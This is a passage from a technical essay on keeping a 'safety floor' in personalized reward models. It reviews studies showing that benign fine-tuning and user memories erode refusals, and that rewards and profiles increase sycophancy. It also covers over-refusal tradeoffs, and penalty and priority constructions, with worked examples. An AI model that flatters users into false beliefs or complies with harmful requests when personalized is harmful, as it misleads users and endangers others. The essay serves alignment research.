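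The losses are larger in datasets with a larger share of pairs on which at least some users disagree. That share is 100% in P-SOUPS, 87% in PersonalLLM and 49% in TL;DR. According to Dong and colleagues, training changes the model less when users mostly agree, because there is little personalization to learn.

The Bradley–Terry rule suggests how this works. Each comparison pushes the reward gap with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice before the update. The push is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.9 when p is 10%. Before fitting, the reward model correctly predicted 65% of choices on TL;DR but only 51% on P-SOUPS, so almost half of the P-SOUPS choices contradicted its predictions. Those choices produce larger corrections, which are more likely to disturb other abilities.

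Pooling opposite choices pushes the reward gaps between responses towards zero. If the model also uses qualities such as detail or expertise to identify good answers, it may lose some of that ability, which would explain why the pooled rewards had larger losses. Dong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Three datasets are too few to establish a rule. The order also depends on how disagreement is measured. At least 30% of users dissent on more pairs in TL;DR than in PersonalLLM, yet TL;DR's individual models lost nothing. Both datasets with losses also use simulated users and cover many kinds of request, while TL;DR contains only summaries.

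### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Suppose a reward model scores a refusal 1.5 points above a harmful answer. One user keeps picking recipes and travel tips that come without warnings, so fitting the model to those choices adds 2 points to any answer without a warning. The harmful answer has no warning and the refusal is mostly a warning, so the harmful answer now scores 0.5 points above the refusal. The safety floor has failed for this user, even though none of their choices were about safety.

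*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures this kind of overlap in language models. It finds the directions in which changing the weights most affects safe behavior, and calculates how much of a fine-tuning update lies along them. Fine-tuning on datasets with a large overlap weakened safety even when their content had no obvious connection to harm.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction-following data weakened refusals much more often than narrow tasks such as school mathematics. Repeating the same training with different random seeds changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

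A fine-tuned model might refuse less because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because that representation has less effect on its answer. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

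The change appeared at the last position before the answer begins, where the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. A probe can show what information is present but not whether the model uses it, though the separation at this position did shrink as refusals weakened.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data preserved the model's internal representation of safety but disrupted the mapping from that representation to a refusal. Random subsets of the data did about as much damage as subsets chosen for how strongly they conflicted with safety. Removing a few suspicious comparisons from a user's history may therefore not be enough to prevent the damage.

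Stock refusals may be part of the problem. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that models learn a fixed refusal sentence quickly, much as they would any other fixed sentence, and that later training easily overwrites it. In one model trained on short, fixed refusals, further training on harmless data raised the rate of harmful answers from 24% to 87%. Refusals that explained the problem with each request helped, but most of the protection was still lost, with the rate rising from 11% to 70%.

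The damage can be temporary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started.

These five studies of fine-tuning tested models that write answers, so their percentages don't apply to reward models. The difference between representing harm and acting on it is still useful for comparing designs. LoRe and similar methods freeze the embedding, so fitting a user can't remove information about harm from it. But the user's weights can give that information too little influence or the wrong sign. An adapter can change both the information and its influence.

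### Narrow data and extreme preferences

If a user picks the blunter answer in all 20 of their comparisons, training keeps widening the reward gap in favor of blunter answers until a penalty or the end of training stops it. Twenty choices between restaurant reviews could produce an extreme preference for bluntness, which the reward could also apply to replies to someone in distress, even though the choices contain no evidence about how blunt those replies should be.

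Information about a user can have a similar effect without any training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave chat models memories of a user's harmless conversations. With GPT-4o, the rate of harmful answers rose from 14.5% without memories to 25–29%, depending on the memory system. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 9% to 21–31%. Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation, because the memories suggest an innocent reason for a request. In one case, a user's interest in hiking led a model to treat a harmful request about fire as a question about campfires.

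They then added conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles. Harmful answers increased mainly in the matching category and stayed level or decreased in the others. Narrow information about someone can therefore weaken safety on the subjects closest to their life. A reward model that uses someone's past choices or profile to score answers could have the same problem, although this experiment didn't include one.

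### When a reward favors agreement

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this kind of flattery, endorsing a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training on a reward increases it. The best policy for a given reward is more sycophantic than the starting policy exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the starting policy's endorsing answers than over its correcting ones.

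For example, suppose a policy endorses a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward scores every endorsing answer 1 point above every correcting one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.7, which raises the rate to 40%. The same training would raise a starting rate of 1% to only 2.7%, so a policy that rarely flatters is harder to shift.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor endorsing a user's mistake. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses endorsing it and 64 correcting it, then scored them all. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring response from a larger set of candidates increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

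They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to pick answers that match their own mistakes. With an individualized reward, the user usually does both. Pooled data might include annotators who know better, but the personal part of the reward learns only from the user.

The evidence that people's choices favor agreement is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF (a dataset of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was justified. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena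 and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These are averages over many people, so a few users could favor agreement much more strongly.

Profiles had a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular simulated user and designed to draw undeserved agreement. Adding that user's one-paragraph profile just before the message raised undeserved agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile made little difference.

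### What persona instructions show about rewards

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model to adopt a personality makes it flatter users more. They use "alignment floor" to mean the alignment a model keeps under every persona, whereas the safety floor is a set of required orderings. In the flattery test, a user confidently stated something false, and the model either corrected the user or agreed. Each rate comes from 20 answers.

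| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Open to new ideas | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 40% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Neurotic | 20% | 45% |
| Skeptical | 15% | 5% |

The paper concludes that personas are safe on the strongly aligned model, Claude, and risky on the weakly aligned one, Nova. The samples are too small to establish either. Nova's rise from 30% to 50% means 10 flattering answers out of 20 instead of 6, and a difference that large would often occur by chance (p = 0.17). The paper defends its conclusion by noting that all five ordinary personas raised Nova's rate, which would have a 3% probability if each were equally likely to raise or lower it. But all five comparisons use the same 20 answers without a persona, so an unusually low rate in those answers would make every persona look worse.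 Claude's 15% is 3 answers out of 20, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

Other studies support the view that models differ in how much they flatter users, but not that strong models are immune. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), information about the user did not increase flattery in GPT 5.1, but memory profiles were associated with more flattery in other models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations and found that they often flattered users. Of the failures it identified, 94% appeared after the first reply, so tests of single answers would miss most of them.

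The effect of personalization also depends on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports that personalized models challenged users' assumptions more when giving advice, but gave up their own position more often when acting as a social peer.

None of these studies trained a reward. A model can resist an instruction to be enthusiastic and still flatter the user once a reward selects its answers. Suppose it endorses a false claim in 15% of its answers, and one user's reward always scores endorsement highest. If the system generates 16 answers and returns the top-scoring one, the user gets an endorsement 93% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁶). So the flat results for Claude don't show that it would be safe to combine with every user's reward.

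### Testing every user's reward

A developer can check for these failures by running the same safety comparisons through every user's reward:

1. Collect comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response, and keep them out of training.
2. Score them with the original shared reward and with each user's reward. If the model reads a profile or past choices, give it that user's real ones.
3. For each user, record how often the safe response scores higher, the smallest reward gap and which comparisons fail.
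4. Report the worst user, the worst 1% of users and the number of users with any failure, as well as the mean.
5. Repeat the test after changing the shared model or refitting a user.

Suppose the reward functions for 990 users rank 98% of the comparisons correctly, and those for another 10 users rank only 40% correctly. The mean accuracy is 97.4%, so the loss looks trivial. Even the worst tenth of users averages 92.2%, because most of them are at 98%. The failure is clear only in the average for the worst 1%, which is 40%. The RewardBench results have the same problem, because the 82% safety score for six P-SOUPS users could mean that all six scored 82%, or that five scored 90% and one scored 42%.

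*One Adapts to Any* reports preference accuracy for the worst-served users as well as the average. Mean accuracy for new PRISM users was 64.9%, but it was 53.2% for the worst-served half and 43.9% for the worst-served fifth. Safety results need to be reported for even smaller groups, because serious failures may affect far fewer people. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which adapts models to people's sensitivity to toxic language, also warns that averages can hide differences between demographic groups.

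The safety floor requires every ordering to hold, so a score of 98% doesn't meet it. On 1,000 comparisons, that score means 20 violations for that user. Comparing these violations with the original reward's errors shows which ones personalization introduced.

Measuring safety for each user is easier than measuring preference accuracy, because the test doesn't need any choices from the user. With 1,000 comparisons, a score of 98% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The amount of computation depends on the design. If the design uses weights on shared reward dimensions, the developer scores each response once, then multiplies the scores by each user's weights. If each of a million users has a separate adapter, the same test requires running the model on 2 billion responses.

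The comparisons should include harmful requests related to each user's interests, where Guo and colleagues found the largest increases. Developers also need to test the personalized policy's written answers, but automatic judges can get these wrong. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Changing the judge or the set of questions also changed the conclusions, so developers should use more than one of each and read a sample of the answers themselves.

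## Deciding what the safety floor contains

Testing every user's reward requires comparisons for which someone has already decided which response is safe. Hardly anyone would dispute that decision when the request is for instructions to make a nerve agent, but people disagree about whether many other requests involve any harm at all. A developer has to write the list of orderings before constraints on a reward model can enforce it.

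### How people judge harm

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). To get borderline cases, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful, and aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle of that range. The benchmark therefore shows where people disagree, but not how often ordinary requests cause disagreement.

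Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper middle of the range. One such prompt was a question about which objects academic papers most often record in cases of self-harm. A nurse might need the answer for work, but someone in crisis might use it to hurt themselves.

Features of the prompt explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts about child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those about psychological or social harm got lower ones. Traits of the raters explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of toxic behavior online tended to give higher ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

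The 2% figure means that someone's education, politics or answers to a personality questionnaire reveal little about what they consider harmful, not that people agree. A person's own ratings reveal more. Li, Mire and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict their ratings of the other 50. It was off by 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it received everybody's average ratings and 26 when it received none. Every other language model they tested also did better with the person's own ratings.

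Some of that gain may come from learning how high or low a person's ratings run overall, rather than which prompts they consider worse. Someone who rates everything 20 points above average can still rank the prompts the same way as other people, and a model given their ratings can learn to add 20 points. The safety floor consists of rankings, so this person's ratings would be no reason to change it.

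### Choosing raters and combining their ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of raters changes a model's behavior. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Each person scored every response on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response gave different scores 85% of the time, although this counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a disagreement. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

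The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The method of combining ratings mattered much more:

| Toxicity ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
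| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement discarded most of the data, since raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences in the table, because averaging worked much better than using one rater's score, and both leave one score per response. Averaging also partly reflects a minority's objection. If two raters give a response 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

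This experiment covers one topic and trains policies rather than reward models, so it can't settle what belongs on the floor. It does show that the answer to "what do people think is harmful?" depends on which raters a developer chooses and how it combines their ratings.

### What nearly everyone agrees on

A developer could limit the floor to cases that nearly all users agree on. Such a floor overrides almost nobody, and the developer doesn't have to claim any moral authority. But the test can't require unanimity, because people sometimes mislabel cases by accident. Suppose 100 people all consider a response harmful, but each has a 2% chance of clicking the wrong button. There is only a 13% chance that all 100 will mark it as harmful, but a 98% chance that at least 95 will.

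Consensus works badly when the harm falls on a few people. A response that demeans 3% of the population may look harmless to everyone else, so it would never reach the threshold. Widespread tolerance can also keep a harmful practice off the list. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is "never justifiable". A floor built on consensus there would have no rule against helping with bribery.

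Supporters of consensus can reply that broad agreement should be sufficient, but not necessary, for putting a case on the floor. Anything that 95% of people consider harmful would go in, and other arguments could add more cases. Supporters can also propose surveying the affected groups separately. This is a sensible way to start the list, but the harder cases still need some other principle.

### A floor that overrides preferences

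Kazeev and Phan don't think users' agreement should decide what the safety floor contains. They want developers to train AI systems for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where most of a population would prefer otherwise. Their main reason is that people's choices conflict with what they say they want, as when people ask for an honest assistant and then reward the one that agrees with them.

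Users could still differ in style and in tradeoffs such as the one between personal ambition and family duty. The limits would hold even when breaking them would help the user. A system could write a persuasive sales pitch but couldn't invent a customer's testimonial. It also couldn't exaggerate a treatment's benefits to get a patient to take it.

One can object that these limits come from one intellectual tradition and that no electorate chose them. Kazeev and Phan reply that each limit can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. For example, one can check a claim's accuracy against the facts and a model's honesty against its own probabilities. They add that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a democratic procedure doesn't guarantee a good norm. They would publish each version of the floor with the reasons for it and let affected communities challenge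 it.

The reply is strongest for accuracy. Lawfulness is harder, because laws can be unjust. The paper notes that 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity, and it defines lawfulness as predictable, evenly applied rules rather than obedience to every statute, but someone still has to decide which laws count. The paper also keeps separate safety boundaries for requests that are legal but harmful. Its principles don't specify those boundaries, so a developer who accepts the whole argument still needs a list of harms.

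### Limits based on harm to others

A more permissive approach lets people have what they want until it hurts someone else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version for a single model that serves many people. It defines a person's welfare as how much better the model's choices suit that person than random choices would. Its method, harm-bounded alignment, maximizes average welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a set minimum.

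Suppose the model chooses between answers A and B for ten people. If it always picks A instead of tossing a coin, nine people gain 1 point each and the tenth loses 4.

| Minimum welfare | How often the model picks A | Each of the nine | The tenth person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +1 | −4 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 62.5% | +0.25 | −1 | +0.125 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on preferences fitted to 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. With no minimum, some people were worse off than they would have been with random choices. A minimum protected them, but average welfare fell as the minimum was raised. Most of that loss came from a small number of people in the position of the tenth person here.

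With individualized rewards, the tenth person could get answer B. A limit is still necessary when one user's answer affects somebody else, as with a harassing message. But the definition of welfare depends only on the preferences of those who took part, so it includes the loss to a user who wants to send the message when the model refuses, but not the harm to the target, who never took part.

The framework partly addresses this by also letting a developer limit how much worse off the others can become when one person's preferences are included. That works only if the data include the people who would be worse off, and a harmful answer often hurts people who aren't in the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such limits concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. They point out that developers already make similar choices, less visibly, when they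 select annotators for pooled training.

### Letting the deployer choose

A deployer, the company that builds a product on a model, may know best what its users need. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) argues that what counts as safe depends on culture, law and the organization involved. A passage that suits a fiction-writing tool could be dangerous in a clinic. The paper's reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so a deployer can change the rules without retraining the model.

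It scored 94.6% F1 on CoSApien, a set of 200 requests in which each of five deployers has its own policy. F1 penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. The best of the other models scored 86.9%.

The same flexibility lets a deployer remove protections. Jiang and colleagues took responses that violated a single category of rules and changed what the policy said about that category:

| Policy on the category | Responses marked unsafe |
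|---|---|
| Original strict rule | 84% |
| Rule deleted | 72% |
| Permissive rule in its place | 14% |

Deleting the rule had little effect, probably because the model had learned common safety norms in training. Explicit permission removed most of the protection but barely changed the results for other categories.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) offers similar control over the policy that writes the answers. A network generates one adapter from whichever safety rules the deployer switches on. Eight rules have 256 possible combinations, so training a separate model for each would be impractical. Switching off a rule made answers in its category less safe. The drop was smaller for violence, which the original model had already learned to refuse. A developer shouldn't rely on refusals left over from earlier training as a safety floor.

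A deployer may profit from permissive settings while its users or outsiders bear the harm. The obvious remedy is a list of prohibited topics that no deployer can change. The system in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first checks each request against a global list, which includes child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. It applies the deployer's policy only if the request matches nothing on that list. If the request does match, the system may refuse or redirect the user, but it may not comply.

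When a request triggered the global list, which deployers cannot change, 99% of the system's answers were safe in the researchers' own test, but only 83% were safe on CoSApien. The second figure is very uncertain because few CoSApien requests triggered the list, but the system did sometimes break the list's rules. Si and colleagues also acknowledge gray areas between the global list and deployers' policies, and call on organizations to audit custom policies.

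### Adding restrictions without removing any

Individual users need a tighter rule than deployers, because users' reward functions are learned from their choices and nobody reviews each one. A one-way rule lets users add restrictions for themselves but not remove the shared ones.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, show how added restrictions can work in a system that recommends films and games. It covers 20 kinds of personal sensitivity for films, such as an aversion to gore. The risk of a film for a user with a given sensitivity is

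risk = max(r, t)

Here r is a weighted average of the film's parental-guide ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. The trigger t is 1 if the film contains the specific thing the user wants to avoid, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the larger of the two numbers, so a trigger can raise it but never lower it. A film counts as unsafe for that user if its risk reaches 0.66. A family film in which a dog dies might have an r of 0.1, but for someone who avoids animal deaths, t is 1, so the risk is also 1 and the film counts as unsafe.

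Of the top five films that GPT-5.2 recommended, 35% violated the user's restriction, compared with 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method. The trained model was somewhat worse at finding films that people had recommended in reply to the same request. Its top ten included 11.1% of them, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2.

The system infers sensitivities from conversations, and it can get them wrong. Human reviewers checked 50 examples and found that the inferred sensitivity fit the user 93% of the time. The films that the dataset counted as acceptable respected the restriction in only 74% of examples.

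A reward model can learn extra restrictions from a user's choices but shouldn't learn permissions from them, because a mistaken restriction does less harm than a mistaken permission. Someone wrongly inferred to be afraid of needles misses a few films, but if a system wrongly infers that someone may receive instructions for a weapon, other people could die.

Some requests that sound like restrictions would weaken the floor. Suppose the floor ranks an answer that offers a crisis line above one that ignores a suicidal message, and a user asks the assistant never to mention crisis lines. Following that request would reverse a shared ranking, so the shared ranking has to take precedence. A new restriction is acceptable only if it doesn't reverse any of the shared rankings.

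The one-way rule can also hinder legitimate work. *Palette* (2026) describes requests that violate general safety rules but are legitimate for a particular user's profession. A toxicologist's question about lethal doses could be an example. The developer can write exceptions for such requests into the list. If the prompt x includes a confirmed professional role, the toxicologist's request is a different case from an anonymous one and can have a different ordering. The provider or deployer has to confirm the role, because a user's past choices can't establish it. No role would get an exception for what *Palette* calls universal harms.

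### Writing the list

These decisions should end up in a written list of cases, each with a mark and a reason. "Shared" means that every user's reward must keep the ordering, and "personal" means that rewards may differ. "Disputed" means that the people responsible haven't settled the question. The entries might look like this:

| Case | Ordering in question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for nerve-agent instructions | Any refusal above the instructions | Shared | Severe harm to others, and nearly everyone agrees |
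| The same request | A curt refusal above a warm one | Personal | Both refusals are safe |
| User insists on a false medical claim | A correction above an endorsement | Shared | Accuracy matters here even if the user prefers agreement |
| Film in which an animal dies | Another film above this one | Personal | It affects only the viewer, who may add a restriction |
| Question about objects used in self-harm | A general answer above a detailed one | Disputed | The risk depends on who is asking |

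Harm ratings can help sort the cases. A response that nearly everyone rates as very harmful is a strong candidate for a shared entry, while one with widely varying ratings needs review. The spread of ratings alone isn't enough to decide the mark, as the bribery example shows.

A disputed case needs an interim rule, because otherwise the outcome will depend on each user's reward. A cautious choice is to keep the original shared reward's ordering for everyone until a named group has reviewed the case, with a set date for the review. This may favor the majority's view until then, so the list should include that caveat.

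Vague entries in the safety floor make tests unreliable. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether guardrails, the models that check conversations for violations, can read a written policy and name every rule that a conversation breaks. A developer can ask human reviewers to do the same with the floor's entries. If two reviewers name different entries for the same conversation, the wording should be revised.

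The developer then turns each entry into several comparisons with varied wording, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, Si and colleagues contrast a question about how morphine relieves pain with one about making fentanyl at home. Without the harmless requests, a reward function that always prefers refusals would pass.

Each entry's mark determines how to read its results. On a shared entry, any reversal is a failure. On a personal entry, users who made opposite choices should get opposite orderings. If they all get the same one, either the model hasn't learned their preferences or the floor restricts more than the list specifies. On a disputed entry, the developer counts how many users' rewards depart from the interim rule and gives that number to the reviewers.

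## Building the safety floor into the reward

A list of shared orderings doesn't make any reward model follow them. Developers have four main ways to enforce the list.

| Construction | What it does | When a safe answer beats an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| Shared penalty | Subtracts the same amount from the reward of every unsafe answer | When the penalty is larger than any advantage the user's own scores can give the unsafe answer |
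| Separate cost | Maximizes the user's reward while keeping average harm within a budget | Usually, but the budget can allow exceptions |
| Strict priority | Compares safety first, and uses the user's reward only between equally safe answers | Always |
| Shared filter | Blocks unsafe answers, whatever their reward | Always in the output, but not necessarily in the reward |

The table assumes a classifier that recognizes every unsafe answer. Real classifiers miss some, and none of the four constructions protects against those. The classifier should receive no information about the user beyond confirmed facts such as a professional role. Otherwise a harmless history could change how it classifies an answer, as it changed the chat models' answers in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

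### How large a shared penalty has to be

With a penalty of size K, user u's reward is

r(x, y, u) = p(x, y, u) − K · h(x, y)

where h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. (Here K is the size of the penalty, not the number of shared dimensions.) Suppose p always lies between −M and M. The reward gap between a safe answer and an unsafe one is

p(safe) − p(unsafe) + K

In the worst case, the user's own score is −M for the safe answer and M for the unsafe one, so the safe answer's total reward is higher by only K − 2M. If K is greater than 2M, every user's reward ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. Otherwise, the floor fails for a user with those extreme scores. The table shows the worst case for M = 3.

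| Penalty K | Safe answer's reward | Unsafe answer's reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | −1 |
| 7 | −3 | 3 − 7 = −4 | +1 |

Any shared score for general quality counts towards M as well, because a harmful answer can be well written.

Measuring M on current users is not enough, since a few very consistent choices can push a user's scores far beyond the earlier range. It is safer to build the limit into the model by replacing the raw personal score q with M · tanh(q/M), which is close to q when q is small and always stays between −M and M. This can still leave room for people's tastes. Someone who picks the same kind of answer 90% of the time has a reward gap of 2.2, and M = 1.2 allows gaps of up to 2.4. Any K above 2.4 then keeps the floor.

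The classifier's uncertainty raises the required penalty. If h is a probability, and the classifier assigns 0.7 to the harmful answer and 0.1 to the refusal, the penalty separates them by only 0.6K. With M = 3, K then has to exceed 10.

### Why the right ordering may not be enough

With K = 7, M = 3 and β = 1, the worst-case gap of 1 only multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A policy that gave the unsafe answer half the time would still give it 27% of the time. To divide the odds by F in the worst case, K has to be at least 2M + β log F, where log is the natural logarithm.

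| Odds of the unsafe answer divided by | K needed with M = 3 | K needed with M = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.8 | 16.2 |

A weaker drift penalty also helps. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between a safe and an unsafe answer divides the odds of the unsafe one by about 22,000. But the policy also moves further towards everything else that scores highly, including answers the reward function overrates by mistake. If the system only returns the top-scoring answer from several candidates, the size of the gap doesn't matter, as long as safe answers score higher than unsafe ones and at least one candidate is safe.

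The penalty's size is also limited if the developer learns it from comparisons instead of choosing it. If annotators pick the unsafe answer by mistake in 2% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry rule fits best when it predicts the safe answer with probability 0.98. That corresponds to a gap of log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, and more comparisons with the same error rate won't increase it. A learned penalty of 3.9 keeps the floor only if M is below 1.95. A gap of 7 would require an error rate below 0.1%, which is unrealistic for human annotators. The developer can use comparisons to learn which answers are unsafe, then set K by hand.

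### Limiting a separate cost

The second construction measures harm with a cost function that is separate from the user's reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) gives the standard form, which maximizes the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a budget b. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, applies this to language models and learns the reward and the cost from separate human judgements. In an individualized version, each user would have their own reward function, and all users would share one cost function.

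Training usually maximizes reward − λ · cost, raising the penalty λ while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. Suppose a policy starts with even odds between a safe and an unsafe answer, β is 1, and the budget allows 1% unsafe answers. For a user who is indifferent between the two, λ has to reach 4.6. For a user whose reward favors the unsafe answer by 6, it has to reach 10.6. A shared λ that works for the first user is therefore far too low for the second.

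The budget also applies only to the average rate of unsafe answers across users. If it allows 1% unsafe answers across 1,000 equally active users, the policy can meet it by giving ten users only unsafe answers and the rest none. Each user therefore needs their own budget, and the most dangerous topics need a separate, much smaller one.

Gong and colleagues warn that errors in the learned reward and cost models carry over into the policy. Their method uses neither model and trains the policy directly on preferences and on labels that mark each behavior as safe or unsafe. These labels are easier for people to supply than comparisons of how harmful two behaviors are, and a developer who has written a safety floor already has them. However, the method is for agents that act over many steps, where errors accumulate. They accept that learning a reward and a cost first works for language models,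 where each answer is a single decision.

### Putting safety strictly first

Under strict priority, the user's reward only decides between answers that are equally safe. If the classifier labels answers either safe or unsafe and personal scores stay between −M and M, this produces the same ranking as any penalty above 2M. But with strict priority, the developer doesn't need to know M. A personal score of 1,000 would outweigh a penalty of 7, but under strict priority it can't rank an unsafe answer above a safe one.

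In the position paper *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for such priorities because, in a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. They want hard limits on safety, legality and privacy to apply before the system optimizes anything else.

They also argue that weighted sums can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score 10, 4 and 0 on safety and 0, 4 and 10 on helpfulness. No weights make the middle policy the best, because the other two average 5 on both measures, so at least one of them always has a higher weighted score. A rule that requires a safety score of at least 4 and then maximizes helpfulness selects the middle policy. This is a good argument against weighting a graded safety score, but not against a large penalty for falling below 4, which would select the same policy.

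The paper offers little direct evidence that weighted rewards cause failures in practice. One of its main examples is a study that found exploitable vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote, but that study did not test whether a weighted reward was responsible.

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, tried to train a language model this way. They say that fully optimizing safety before helpfulness isn't feasible for a large neural network, so they approximate it by comparing answers. The model writes several answers, scores them itself for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved one. They then train it to prefer the more harmless answer of a pair, or the more helpful one if the two are equally harmless. The table gives the scores GPT-4o assigned to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to two sets of safety-related requests.

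| | SafeRLHF: harmlessness | SafeRLHF: helpfulness | WildGuard: harmlessness | WildGuard: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| *SPA* | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 |

*SPA* improved both scores on both sets. On WildGuard, though, ordinary fine-tuning gave the most harmless answers, so under a strict priority on harmlessness, that model would rank first despite its unhelpful answers. Huang and colleagues set a less strict goal, in which a model must reach a safety threshold before helpfulness counts.

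A threshold also answers the most common objection to strict priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports ranking moral requirements in levels, but points out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so "do not kill", taken literally, might forbid it. Classifier scores create the same problem. If the estimated chance of harm is 1.0% for a refusal and 1.1% for a useful answer about aspirin, strict priority picks the refusal whatever the user prefers. Treating everything below 5% as equally safe solves this, but the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and small scoring errors can move an answer across the cut-off.

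Another objection is that a safety floor reduces helpfulness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tested methods on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods that focused on maximizing harmlessness typically sacrificed a lot of helpfulness. A floor that covers only a few listed cases limits this loss because safety takes priority only in those cases.

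### Blocking answers with a shared filter

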